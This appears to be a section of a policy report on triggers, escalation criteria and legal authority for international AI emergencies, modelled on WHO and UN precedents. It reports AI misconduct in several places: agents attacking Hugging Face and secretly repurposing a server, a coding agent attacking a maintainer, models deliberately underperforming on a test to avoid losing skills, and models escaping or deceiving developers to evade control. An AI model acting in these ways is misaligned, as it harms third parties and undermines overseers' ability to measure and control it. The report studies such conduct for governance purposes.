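COVID-19 led to two sets of negotiations. In January 2022, the WHO's Executive Board urged members to consider amending the Regulations, while world leaders called for a separate pandemic treaty (Berman 2024). Members adopted a reduced package of amendments on 1 June 2024, and it took effect on 19 September 2025.

The best-known change is a new level of alarm above the PHEIC, the "pandemic emergency". The Council of the European Union's *International Health Regulations (2005)* reproduces the definition. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC that involves a communicable disease and meets four further conditions:

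- The disease has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds what their health systems can handle, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, fair and stronger international action that involves the whole of government and society.

Because a high risk is enough to meet the first three criteria, the Director-General can act before hospitals are full. Tedros first applied the definition in May 2026, when he found that the Ebola outbreak was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. The new level does not resolve the committee's complaint of January 2020, because members who think the evidence falls just short of a PHEIC still have no formal warning below it. Several countries had proposed a regional alert, but negotiators left it out.

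The amendments also require each state to name a national authority to coordinate how it carries out the Regulations. They set up a committee of member states to help with implementation and a mechanism to find money for poorer countries. Declaring a pandemic emergency does not by itself give the WHO power to close borders or order lockdowns.

Declaring a pandemic emergency would have a more concrete effect under the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. The agreement describes a system in which laboratories share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and participating drug companies share what they make from them. The companies would agree in advance that, in a pandemic emergency, they would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produce them, at least half of it as a donation.

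The system does not work yet, because states have not yet agreed on the annex that will set out its details. They missed the original target of May 2026, and in July WHO (2026) reported progress but said more talks were needed. The agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications. In October UN members adopted a political declaration on pandemics, which WHO (2026) welcomed as a reaffirmation of solidarity, but it is not a substitute for the agreement because such declarations create no legal duties.

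The United States stayed out of both reforms. President Trump began withdrawing from the WHO on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and American membership ended a year later. In July 2025 his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, also rejected the amendments, arguing that their vague terms would give the WHO influence over American health policy. The amendments give this argument little support, since the WHO's recommendations are still only advice. But the Regulations let any state reject an amendment within a fixed period and remain under the older version. The WHO now has to apply different versions of the Regulations to different states, and it has lost the member that used to be its largest donor.

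### Two alarms for one outbreak

Africa has had its own emergency declaration since 2022, when the African Union gave its public health agency, Africa CDC, the power to declare a "public health emergency of continental security". Support for an African agency had grown after the slow response to Ebola in 2014, and the unequal supply of COVID-19 vaccines strengthened the case for giving it its own powers. Africa CDC first used this power on 13 August 2024, in response to mpox, and the WHO declared its own emergency the next day.

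A week before Africa CDC's declaration, Tedros had announced that he would convene his committee, so the declaration at most influenced a WHO decision already in progress. By September the two organisations had a joint plan with a single budget, which limited any confusion.

The WHO ended its mpox emergency in September 2025, while Africa CDC kept its own in force. Both declared emergencies over Ebola in 2026. Four months after Africa CDC's declaration, a group of its advisers recommended keeping the emergency in place, according to allAfrica's *Ebola Response Shows Progress, but Outbreak Remains a Continental Emergency*.

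Africa has good reason to want the power to declare emergencies itself, because it has twice waited too long for help. Two organisations are also less likely than one to miss or play down an outbreak. But Africa CDC's statute does not define a continental emergency. Its advisers wrote their own criteria in 2024 while considering mpox, and a different group could change them during the next outbreak. Neither body can supply enough vaccines and staff by itself, so when either declares an emergency, it has to appeal to many of the same donors.

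## Setting the trigger for an AI emergency

The WHO's Emergency Committees sometimes gave opposite advice on similar facts, partly because their criteria left so much open to interpretation. For AI, governments could agree in advance on a clearer trigger, a condition that starts an emergency procedure when met. Requiring proof of harm may delay the response until it is too late to contain a stolen model, but if every strange test result sets off the trigger, companies and governments will soon ignore it.

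### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm already done | More than 50 deaths | Accidents with visible victims | Thefts, escapes and new capabilities before anyone is hurt |
| A listed event | Theft of a dangerous model's weights | Known dangers, before the harm | Anything not on the list |
| A capability threshold | A model that can break into well-defended systems unaided | Dangerous models before release | Skills that nobody tests; accidents with weaker models |
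| An abnormal rate of change | AI-assisted fraud doubles in a month | Scattered harm that is getting worse | One-off disasters; harm that rises slowly |

California's SB 53 requires developers to report most types of incident only once they have caused harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, but theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The only type that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawmakers chose this approach deliberately, and an analysis for the California Legislature records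 that amendments narrowed some types to incidents that "actually result in harm".

Under these rules, the theft of a model's weights would not be reportable until somebody was hurt, even if the model could help design a pathogen. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that the developer would see the theft but probably not the injuries, which might happen months later in another country.

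The EU AI Act sets a lower bar. A "serious incident" can be a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The Act does not define "serious" in numbers, and to apply the part about rights, an engineer would need to know every relevant rule and what counts as breaking it. Gomez and colleagues want officials to translate such terms into measurable signs before an incident happens. But harm triggers rarely produce false alarms, because it is hard to dispute that, for example, 50 people have died.

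The procedure can start earlier if it is triggered by any event on a set list. The WHO already uses such a list, under which a single case of smallpox must be reported. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) defends this approach for a few AI dangers where the time to intervene is short and nobody can see both the cause and the eventual harm. The list needs regular updating. Each entry also needs careful wording, as the Hugging Face attack discussed below shows.

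A capability threshold can trigger a response before any incident occurs. China is a useful case because it already has a graded system for AI incidents. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs monitoring. In September 2025, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery.

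These levels apply once something has gone wrong. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* proposes adding capability thresholds for the prevention and monitoring phases. Before registering a model, a developer would have to name several dangerous abilities the model does not yet have, and the safeguards it would add if a later model acquired them. A voluntary framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI uses similar thresholds. A model that approaches a "yellow line" gets more protection and oversight, and one that crosses a "red line", for example by making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, can face limits on release or further development.

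Such thresholds depend on someone running the tests and sharing the results. A Concordia survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published any risk test results. Test results can also be inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold.

The fourth kind of trigger suits harm that never stops. According to OpenAI figures cited by Gomez and colleagues, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. No single conversation would justify declaring an international emergency, and if the total did, the emergency would never end. Financial regulators have the same problem with fraud, so they watch for losses that exceed an agreed tolerance. For ChatGPT, a rise from 0.07% to 0.14% in a month would mean more than half a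 million additional people showing these signs. But AI companies publish figures only occasionally and use different definitions, so nobody yet knows what a normal month looks like.

The choice of measure also matters for a trigger based on how fast capabilities improve. GPT-6 Astra was far above earlier models on ARC-AGI-3 but roughly on trend in Epoch's index, so only a trigger based on ARC-AGI-3 would have gone off. This kind of trigger would also miss a steady climb to a dangerous level. The policy director of METR raised this worry about a "frog-boiling effect" after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A fixed threshold would catch a steady climb, which is a good reason to use both kinds of trigger.

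### Eight gates from detection to escalation

Gomez and colleagues combine several of these triggers in a flowchart. They picked eight criteria from 27 candidates and arranged them as gates. The flowchart gives each incident one of three results: "escalate", which calls for an international response; "alert", which means informing or supporting other countries; or "discard".

1. Was AI a cause? The assessor discards the incident only if fairly confident that AI played no part. If the evidence is thin, the incident stays in while others investigate.
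2. Is the system in scope? In principle the framework excludes no field, including the military.
3. Has a listed event happened? The list has three entries: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; uncontained theft of the weights of a model that would make serious misuse much easier; and a developer that lacks "confirmed ability" to correct or shut down its system. Any one of them means immediate escalation.
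4. Is the incident part of a pattern? The assessor looks for related incidents within about 30 days if they share a technical component, 60 if they share a setting or group of users, and 90 if different models show the same behaviour. Related incidents then count as one.
5. How bad is the harm? The assessor first checks whether it falls into one of ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss or privacy, and then rates it from 1 to 5. A 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") in any category means escalation.
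6. Does stopping the spread require other countries? Confirmed harm in two countries is enough to escalate. If harm is still spreading across a border, the incident escalates when containing it requires action abroad or the harm is irreversible. Otherwise it becomes an alert.
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others? If so, the incident escalates even though it has stopped spreading.
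8. Was it a near miss? The result is an alert if the harm would have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could affect other developers or countries. Everything else is discarded.

Gate 7 needs the most explanation because "permanent" can mean several things. If someone plants false data in a model's training material, engineers may be able to block the source within hours, but removing the effect may require retraining the model, and public trust may take years to recover. Gomez and colleagues therefore assess four layers: stopping the process, regaining control, restoring the technology and restoring society. For each layer they define D, the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1.

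Nobody knows D on the first day, so the assessor uses the worst value that fits the evidence and revises it later. This reasoning comes from environmental economics, where Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when damage may be permanent and its effects are uncertain, keeping options open until more is known has value. But early evidence rules out very little, so an assessor who always uses the worst value will escalate many incidents that turn out to be minor.

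### Ten incidents, sorted by the framework's authors

Gomez and colleagues tried the gates on ten documented incidents.

| Incident | Result | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state use Claude to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity |
| Users of the chatbot Grok make sexualised images of real people, including children | Escalate | Spread across borders |
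| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Spread across borders |
| Russian military intelligence funds an AI-assisted influence campaign | Escalate | Severity, as a cluster |
| Websites linked to Russia plant propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severity, as a cluster |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposes about 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
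| A coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer | Alert | Near miss |
| Indian police disrupt an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israel's army reportedly uses AI to choose targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
| A ChatGPT user whose violent chats OpenAI had flagged carries out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI not a cause |

The test is weaker than the neat results suggest. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents, applied their own framework and judged how well it had worked. They acknowledge that other assessors might have answered differently. They also had no independent list of right answers, so the exercise shows how the framework sorts incidents but not whether it sorts them correctly. The ten cases are not fully separate either, because the planted propaganda was part of the Russian influence campaign.

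Some results do not follow the framework's rules. Gomez and colleagues discard the Gaza case as military, although the rules exclude no field and the case had the highest estimated severity of the ten. They suggest that a future version could refer such cases to another body. They also give the Grok images a combined severity of 3 in one passage and 4 to 5 in another. The incident escalates either way, but if the scale's designers cannot settle on a score, officials working overnight will struggle to use the scale.

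The ricin case shows the hardest problem, which is judging an incident when AI's role is uncertain. The accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and there was no public evidence that he had used AI. If investigators had confirmed that AI gave him expert help with making the poison, the case would have escalated immediately under gate 3. The police and possibly an AI company held the evidence, and neither was likely to share it quickly. The framework's own rule is to keep an incident under consideration while others investigate an uncertain AI role, but Gomez and colleagues discarded this one. They then asked whether the framework needs a "hold for investigation" result. It probably does, at least where the suspected weapon could kill many people.

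The exercise also led them to criticise existing rules. The long version of their paper identifies three design faults, and a shorter version adds a fourth:

- Rules that wait for confirmed harm miss thefts and escapes until it may be too late.
- Rules that judge incidents one at a time miss harm that builds up. At the peak, Grok users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, none of which would have triggered a response alone.
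- Legal terms such as "infringement of obligations" are too vague to test under time pressure.
- Rules built for single events cannot handle harm that is always present, such as the psychological effects of chatbots.

The first fault is the best supported because anyone can check it against the text of SB 53. The others depend more on how the team interpreted particular cases.

### The Hugging Face attack under two sets of rules

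Gomez and colleagues finished the long paper in April, three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The table below is this report's own application of their criteria to the public facts as of 19 and 20 July, not an assessment by the team.

| Gate | Answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI a cause? | Unclear to Hugging Face at first; yes from 20 July | Continue |
| 2. In scope? | Yes | Continue |
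| 3. Listed event? | Possibly, loss of control | Escalate on a strict reading |
| 4. Part of a pattern? | Probably, though most of the related incidents were still unknown | Continue |
| 5. Severe harm? | Stolen code and keys, probably level 3 | Continue |
| 6. Help needed from other countries? | Probably not; OpenAI could stop the agents itself | Continue, or alert if harm was still spreading abroad |
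| 7. Permanent damage abroad? | None known; engineers can replace stolen keys | Continue |
| 8. Near miss? | Yes; other developers ran similar tests | Alert |

The result depends on how the assessor reads "confirmed ability" in gate 3. A strict assessor would escalate, because OpenAI had not confirmed that it could shut the agents down in the five and a half hours before responders began stopping them. A more relaxed assessor would note that OpenAI still controlled the computers. On the relaxed reading, the incident reaches gate 8 and becomes an alert. Gomez and colleagues took the relaxed view of the coding agent that attacked a maintainer.

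SB 53 probably requires no report. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and nothing public suggests damage near $1 billion. According to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that evades its developer's control, but an actual loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. The clause on deception might still apply, but lawyers could argue about whether agents that secretly turned a server into a message board were deceiving OpenAI, and whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

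The attack would not have required a report under SB 53 because nobody was injured. It took place during internal testing, but this would not have excluded it. According to Counsel Stack, a legal database, a report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model, so lawmakers had such cases in mind.

An international alert on 20 July could have prompted other governments to ask their own developers about similar tests. It would have come ten days before Anthropic disclosed its breaches and almost two months before Google confirmed its own. But neither set of rules would have stopped the attack, because both apply only after somebody has recognised an incident, and OpenAI did not recognise this one until eight days after it began.

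### When a false alarm is worth the cost

Any trigger designed to activate before harm occurs will sometimes be wrong, so a government must decide how sure it needs to be that an emergency is real before it acts.

Suppose acting costs C, whether or not the emergency is real. A real emergency would cause a loss of L, and acting in time would prevent a share e of that loss. If the probability that the emergency is real is p, the expected benefit of acting is p × e × L. Acting is worthwhile when this exceeds the cost, or

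p > C/(eL).

If suspending a widely used model for two weeks would cost $2 billion and prevent half of the $200 billion loss from a real emergency, suspension is worthwhile when the probability of an emergency exceeds 2/(0.5 × 200), or 2%. These figures are invented, but the threshold will be low whenever the possible loss is much larger than the cost of acting.

Now suppose only one alert in 200 is real, and experts have a quick test that catches 90% of real emergencies and wrongly flags 5% of the other alerts. For 20,000 alerts, the test would give these results:

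| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 995 | 1,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 18,905 | 18,915 |
| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

A flagged alert is real in 90 of 1,085 cases, or about 8% of the time. Most flagged alerts are false, but suspending the model is still justified because 8% is well above the 2% break-even point. On average, each suspension would cost $2 billion and prevent about $8.3 billion in losses. Without the test, an alert has only a 0.5% chance of being real, so suspending the model would not be worth the cost.

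The conclusion is most sensitive to L, which is also the hardest figure to estimate. If a real emergency would cost $20 billion instead of $200 billion, the threshold rises to 20% and the same flagged alert no longer justifies a suspension. People who disagree about AI emergencies often disagree about L without realising it. A government that fears an engineered pandemic will see little cost in suspensions that seem absurd to one that expects, at worst, a week of disruption at some hospitals.

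Delay can also raise the threshold, from 2% to 10% if the model spreads during a two-day wait for better evidence and a suspension would then prevent only 10% of the loss. Suspending the model would have been worthwhile on the first day but no longer is on the third, unless the new evidence has made the emergency look more likely.

### Graded alarms and lost trust

The formula also shows why a single level of alarm works badly. A phone call to the developer costs far less than a suspension, so it is justified at a much lower probability of an emergency. The table uses the same $200 billion loss with three invented measures. The last column gives the minimum probability at which each measure is worth its extra cost compared with the one above it.

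| Measure | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call in experts and save the logs | $20 million | 5% | 0.2% |
| Suspend one model for two weeks | $2 billion | 50% | 2.2% |
| Shut down much of a country's cloud computing | $40 billion | 80% | 63% |

An untested alert has a 0.5% chance of being real, which is enough to justify calling in experts. A flagged alert justifies a suspension, but not a shutdown of cloud services. With only one alarm level, officials would have to either ignore most alerts or treat all of them as disasters.

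China made a graded response to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. The authorities acted without having to show that a catastrophe was under way. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that a government vulnerability database warned in February that others could take over the agent. In March the national computer emergency team warned that the agent might delete emails and important business data. Regulators also restricted its use at state-owned firms and government agencies.

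Even well-judged alarms can damage trust. On the figures above, a body that received 200 alerts a year would suspend a model about 11 times a year, at a total cost of some $22 billion. There is a 42% chance that the first ten suspensions would all be false alarms. Few governments would keep paying for this, even if the calculation justified the suspensions. Some evidence from weather warnings suggests that people stop listening after false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false.

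Lost trust then makes the next alarm less useful. If enough companies ignored a suspension order to cut the share of the loss it prevented from 50% to 12%, acting on a flagged alert would barely break even. The simple formula leaves out this effect because it treats each decision separately. A body that expects to issue many alarms should therefore require a higher probability than C/(eL) before acting, at least for measures that disrupt people's lives. It could also announce in advance how many false alarms it expects. If officials have said to expect ten for every real one, they will be in a better position after the fifth false alarm than if they had promised certainty.

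### When the test stops working

These calculations assume that the test stays accurate, but tests of AI models become less useful as the models improve. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures skill at exploiting software flaws. A model twice as capable would also score 100%, so a threshold on that test cannot distinguish a worrying model from a far more dangerous one. Whoever sets the trigger has to keep harder tests in reserve and move the threshold to them before models reach the top score on the old test.

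The test setup can also determine whether a trigger is met. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, so if the trigger were a score of 80%, only the second result would set off an alarm. The rules would need to fix the harness in advance or require testers to use the best one available. For dangerous skills, requiring the best one is safer, since an attacker would use it too.

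A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In a 2024 experiment, the evaluation group Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test and a document saying that developers would remove their arithmetic skills if they scored high. Several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, deliberately did worse. The setup was artificial and does not show that today's models hide dangerous abilities. But it closely resembles an emergency trigger, because in both a high score leads to restrictions.

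In the example above, suppose such behaviour cut the share of real emergencies that the test catches from 90% to 45%. A flagged alert would still be real about 4% of the time, so acting on it would remain worthwhile. But the test would miss 55 of every 100 real emergencies instead of 10, and nobody would see that it was failing. Testers can reduce the risk by disguising tests as ordinary work and comparing the scores with the model's behaviour in everyday use. They can also follow Anthropic's approach with Claude Opus 4 and treat a threshold as crossed when they cannot rule it out. This produces more false alarms, which is acceptable for precautions that cause little disruption but not for a worldwide suspension.

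### Automatic triggers and human judgement

A trigger can start a measure automatically or only require someone to make a decision. The argument for automatic triggers is speed. Gomez and colleagues cite research in which a single doctored image could compromise up to a million AI agents as they passed it to one another, while governments need hours or days to coordinate. Stock exchanges have a similar problem with sudden crashes, so American exchanges use automatic halts that don't require anyone to judge how serious a crash is. They normally halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, halt it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%.

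Automatic rules can also make things worse. When Chinese exchanges introduced a similar rule in January 2016, with limits at 5% and 7%, it closed the markets twice in four trading days. Investors apparently rushed to sell before the halt, and regulators dropped the rule. An AI developer approaching a threshold could likewise rush to release a model before the restrictions applied, or train it to score just below the threshold. An automatic shutdown that affects many systems at once can itself be an emergency. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers.

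People can take account of circumstances that the rule's drafters did not foresee. They are also slower than an automatic trigger and easier to pressure, and the WHO's experience suggests that their decisions will be inconsistent. The best division between automatic triggers and human decisions probably depends on how easy the measure is to reverse. Saving logs, alerting the experts and pausing a single test do little harm if the alarm is false, so they can start automatically. Suspending a model that hospitals rely on should require a decision by a named person.

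The automatic measures could take effect before anyone judges whether they are needed, and a senior official could then cancel them by giving a written reason. Under this rule, OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have paused the test until someone explained in writing why it was safe to continue.

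## Who could give orders, on what legal basis and for how long

A warning achieves little unless someone has the authority to act on it. OpenAI's managers could have stopped the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack with a phone call, but no international official could have ordered them to. Giving an official that power would be a large step, and an emergency body could do useful work with less authority.

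### Five levels of authority

| Authority | Institution that has it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| To convene | UN Secretary-General | Nobody has to act on what a meeting concludes |
| To assess and publish without a state's consent | Financial Action Task Force | Most of the evidence comes from governments |
| To recommend | WHO | Governments can ignore the advice |
| To bind states | UN Security Council | Five countries have a veto |
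| To direct companies | International Seabed Authority, for deep-sea mining | Covers only companies under contract to it |

The Secretary-General could already call governments together over an AI emergency, and the Security Council could give them binding orders if enough of its members agreed. The other three institutions have no comparable role in AI.

Publishing findings can put strong pressure on those named. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental group that fights money laundering, keeps a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, and a country cannot veto its own listing. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF working paper that a listing cuts capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. An AI body that could announce that a model had escaped and that its developer had not contained it would have some of the same leverage over a company that needs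 customers and investors. But the body would first have to learn of the escape, and the company holds most of the evidence.

States can ignore recommendations more easily than orders. *Provoking Barriers*, an article on the 2014 Ebola outbreak, reports that nearly a quarter of states imposed trade and travel barriers against the WHO's advice in both that outbreak and the 2009 influenza pandemic. It argues that declaring an emergency may even encourage such barriers as long as states face no consequences for ignoring the advice.

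The Seabed Authority's council can order a company to suspend mining to prevent serious harm to the ocean. It has this power because no state owns the deep seabed and because each company signs a contract before it explores. Data centres, by contrast, stand on national territory. Companies can also try to bypass the Authority. In 2025 a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, applied for a mining permit from the United States, which has never joined the treaty that created the Authority.

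The European Commission comes closest to this level for AI. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a developer that doesn't comply. This power covers only the EU market, and no institution has an equivalent power worldwide.

### Four routes to a binding order

| Route | Who can block it | Speed | Reaches a company? |
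|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty that delegates power | Any state, by staying out | Years to agree; hours to use | Only through national law or a contract |
| A Security Council decision | Any of the five permanent members, or any seven of the 15 members | Days or weeks | Only through national law |
| Consent given in advance | The state or company, before signing or by refusing later | Months to agree; minutes to use | Yes, if the company has signed |
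| National law that takes effect on an international finding | Each country's legislature and courts | Months or years to pass; hours to use | Yes, within that country |

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets two-thirds of its members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. The two-thirds must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limits then bind even the members that voted against them. In practice the members have always agreed by consensus, and changes normally take effect after six months. An AI treaty could give a similar majority the power to order a suspension within hours.

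Any country could still stay out, and in the United States 34 of the 100 senators can block ratification. Even if a treaty were ratified, orders made under it might not bind a developer. In 2006 an American appeals court held that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members on exemptions for a pesticide were political commitments that US courts could not enforce. A developer could argue the same about an order to suspend a model, unless Congress had passed a law giving such orders legal effect.

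### The Security Council's Ebola test

The Security Council could give binding orders without a new treaty. Once it determines under Article 39 of the UN Charter that something threatens international peace, Chapter VII lets it impose measures that every UN member must carry out. It made that determination about the Ebola outbreak in West Africa on 18 September 2014. The vote was unanimous and 130 countries co-sponsored the text, which the American representative called a record, according to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014).

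That finding allowed the Council to give governments orders, but it gave none. In Resolution 2177, the Council "encourages", "calls on" and "urges", and it "decides" only to keep the matter on its agenda. It called on states to lift border restrictions and on airlines and shipping companies to keep serving the region. It also urged states to follow the WHO's temporary recommendations, which remained voluntary.

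Nor was the Council quick. It acted 41 days after the WHO had declared an emergency and 20 days after the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had written to ask for a coordinated response. The Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, told the meeting that cases were doubling every three weeks. At that rate they would have grown by a factor of

2^(41/21) ≈ 3.9

between the WHO's declaration and the resolution. The most practical step announced that day was Ban's own decision to set up a UN emergency health mission, with an advance team due in the region before the end of the month.

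The Council can go much further when its most powerful members want it to. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) describes how it adopted Resolution 1373 within three weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, without public debate. The resolution obliged every state to criminalise support for terrorists, freeze suspects' assets and tighten border controls. It drew on a 1999 treaty that only a minority of states had joined, so the Council bound the rest to rules they had not yet accepted. The Council did not use its power to bind states in its Ebola resolution, but six days later it again placed binding duties on all states, this time to stop people travelling to fight for Islamic State.

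For AI, the veto severely limits this route. A decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each block it by voting against. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on action under Chapter VII. The United States could therefore vote on an order to suspend an American model, and China on an order to suspend a Chinese one. Each would probably veto an order against its own developer unless it had already decided to stop the model, and it would then have little need for a Council order.

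The Council might be more useful against a stolen model. If copies were running in a dozen countries, and the United States and China both wanted them gone, the Council could require all other countries to shut them down. Those countries might reasonably object to a system that binds everyone except the countries that build the models. Brazil, India and Pakistan were among those that objected in 2004, when the Council made general rules binding on all countries for a second time, but they lacked the votes to stop it.

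Agreement looks distant even on smaller steps. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* finds that the permanent members do not agree enough to create a Council body or a new agenda item on AI. It instead recommends regular briefings and some clarity about when AI could count as a threat under Article 39. According to Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting*, Russia has questioned whether the Council should discuss AI at this stage.

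### Consent in advance and national law

States or companies could agree beforehand to obey a specified order if a specified event occurred, but they may later change their minds. The African Union's founding act allows it to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. In December 2015 its security council authorised 5,000 troops for Burundi and gave the government 96 hours to accept them. Burundi refused, although it had joined the Union on those terms, and a month later the other leaders backed down.

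Technology might make it harder for countries to withdraw their consent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) mentions proposals under which countries would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them could halt development by withholding its key. Each country would then have a veto over the others' data centres, and a hostile government could use that veto as a weapon. Finke's own plan assumes that no such system exists.

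A contract with a company is simpler and could take effect while governments were still negotiating. A developer could promise to pause a model when a named body asked, and a cloud provider could promise to cut off a customer. But a company that breaks its promise may face only a lawsuit, which would come too late. Its government might even forbid it to comply with the request, as the EU has forbidden its companies to comply with certain American sanctions since 1996.

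The fourth route, a national law that gives an international body's decisions automatic effect, reaches companies most reliably. Since 2016 Switzerland has automatically applied changes to the Security Council's sanctions lists, so Swiss banks must freeze a newly listed person's money without waiting for a Swiss government decision. A country could likewise pass a law under which a finding by an AI body would immediately suspend a model. Such laws in the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier developers.

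The 2009 influenza pandemic is a warning about tying national action to an international body's findings. *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola* (Heath, 2016) describes critics' charge that the WHO's decisions set off actions inside countries, sometimes without any review by national authorities. The official review recommended separating national triggers from the WHO's alert phases. Legislators who remember this will hesitate to let a foreign body's finding bind their most valuable companies.

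A weaker version might be acceptable to more governments. The finding could suspend the model for 72 hours unless the home government cancelled the suspension and published its reasons. The government would still make the final decision, but it could no longer block an order by doing nothing.

### One director, a committee, a vote or two keys

A single director can decide in an hour, but giving one person the decision does not guarantee speed. The WHO's 2014 Ebola declaration came after 138 days, and its 2026 declaration came after two.

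An expert committee should correct a director's mistakes, but Heath's account suggests that the WHO's committee was poorly placed to do so during the 2009 pandemic. Its members' names were secret at the time, and it met only when the Director-General asked, usually to consider a proposal from her staff. Her draft statement was circulated during the meeting, so everyone knew what she wanted, and the committee made every decision by consensus.

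To bring disagreement into the open, Heath proposes that each expert write down before a meeting what should be done and why, and perhaps what evidence would change that advice. Heath also wants a wider mix of members, because doctors were giving advice that affected trade and civil rights. An AI body would face the same problem, since the engineer best able to tell whether a model has escaped may not know what happens to a hospital when its cloud service stops.

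A vote among governments carries more political weight, but the result depends on how votes are allocated. At the IMF, votes roughly follow economic size and the biggest decisions need 85%, so the United States, with more than 16%, can block them alone. If an AI body allocated votes by computing power, the United States would probably dominate it, while allocating them by population would favour India and China. The Montreal Protocol's double majority requires the support of both developed and developing countries, which avoids both results but lets either group block a decision. Any vote also takes time, because delegates have to consult their governments.

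Under a two-key system, a technical body would have to find that an emergency exists and a political body would have to approve the response. Suppose the technical body backs action in 90% of real emergencies and 5% of false alarms, and the political body, judging separately, backs it in 80% and 20% respectively.

| Who must agree | Real emergencies acted on | False alarms acted on |
|---|---|---|
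| Technical body alone | 90% | 5% |
| Both bodies | 72% | 1% |
| Either body | 98% | 24% |

If one alert in 200 is real, as before, adding the second key raises the share of orders that are justified from about 8% to about 27%, but it also raises the number of real emergencies missed from 10 in every 100 to 28. These figures are invented, and they overstate the benefit of the second key because they assume independent judgments, whereas the politicians will have read the technical finding. Even so, two keys make sense for measures that would do great damage if the alarm were false, and one key for measures that would do little.

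After the 2009 pandemic, some people suggested something similar for the WHO, with one committee for science and another for policy. Nobody pressed the idea. Heath notes that it could have doubled the number of meetings and created conflicts over who was in charge.

How much a second party's approval matters depends on how fast the emergency moves. Heath is sceptical of what aid workers call the "myth of speed", since health emergencies last for months and leave time for argument and revision. This is true of Ebola but less true of AI agents that needed under two days to get from stolen keys to private code. Taking decisions in stages can partly reconcile the need for speed with the need for a second approval. A director could order an easily reversible measure alone for 72 hours, the experts would have to confirm it within that time, and governments would have to approve anything longer.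 The risk is that governments will seldom overrule a measure already in place.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

Crises tend to leave international organisations with more power. Kreuder-Sonnen calls a sudden expansion of power in a crisis an "authority leap" and compares what follows to a ratchet, which turns only one way. The Security Council made law for the whole world in 2001 and did so again in 2004, 2014 and 2017. The WHO issued travel warnings during SARS without a mandate, and its members then gave it the power to do so permanently. In the euro crisis, the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the IMF attached strict conditions to rescue loans. By 2015 they could review, and potentially veto, Greek laws on economic and financial matters.

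Kreuder-Sonnen gives several reasons why emergency powers last. The states that benefit from them usually have the votes to keep them, and in the Security Council any permanent member can veto the repeal of a measure. Repeated practice can also change international law, so a breach that nobody punishes becomes a precedent. Courts are reluctant to strike down a rescue measure during a crisis.

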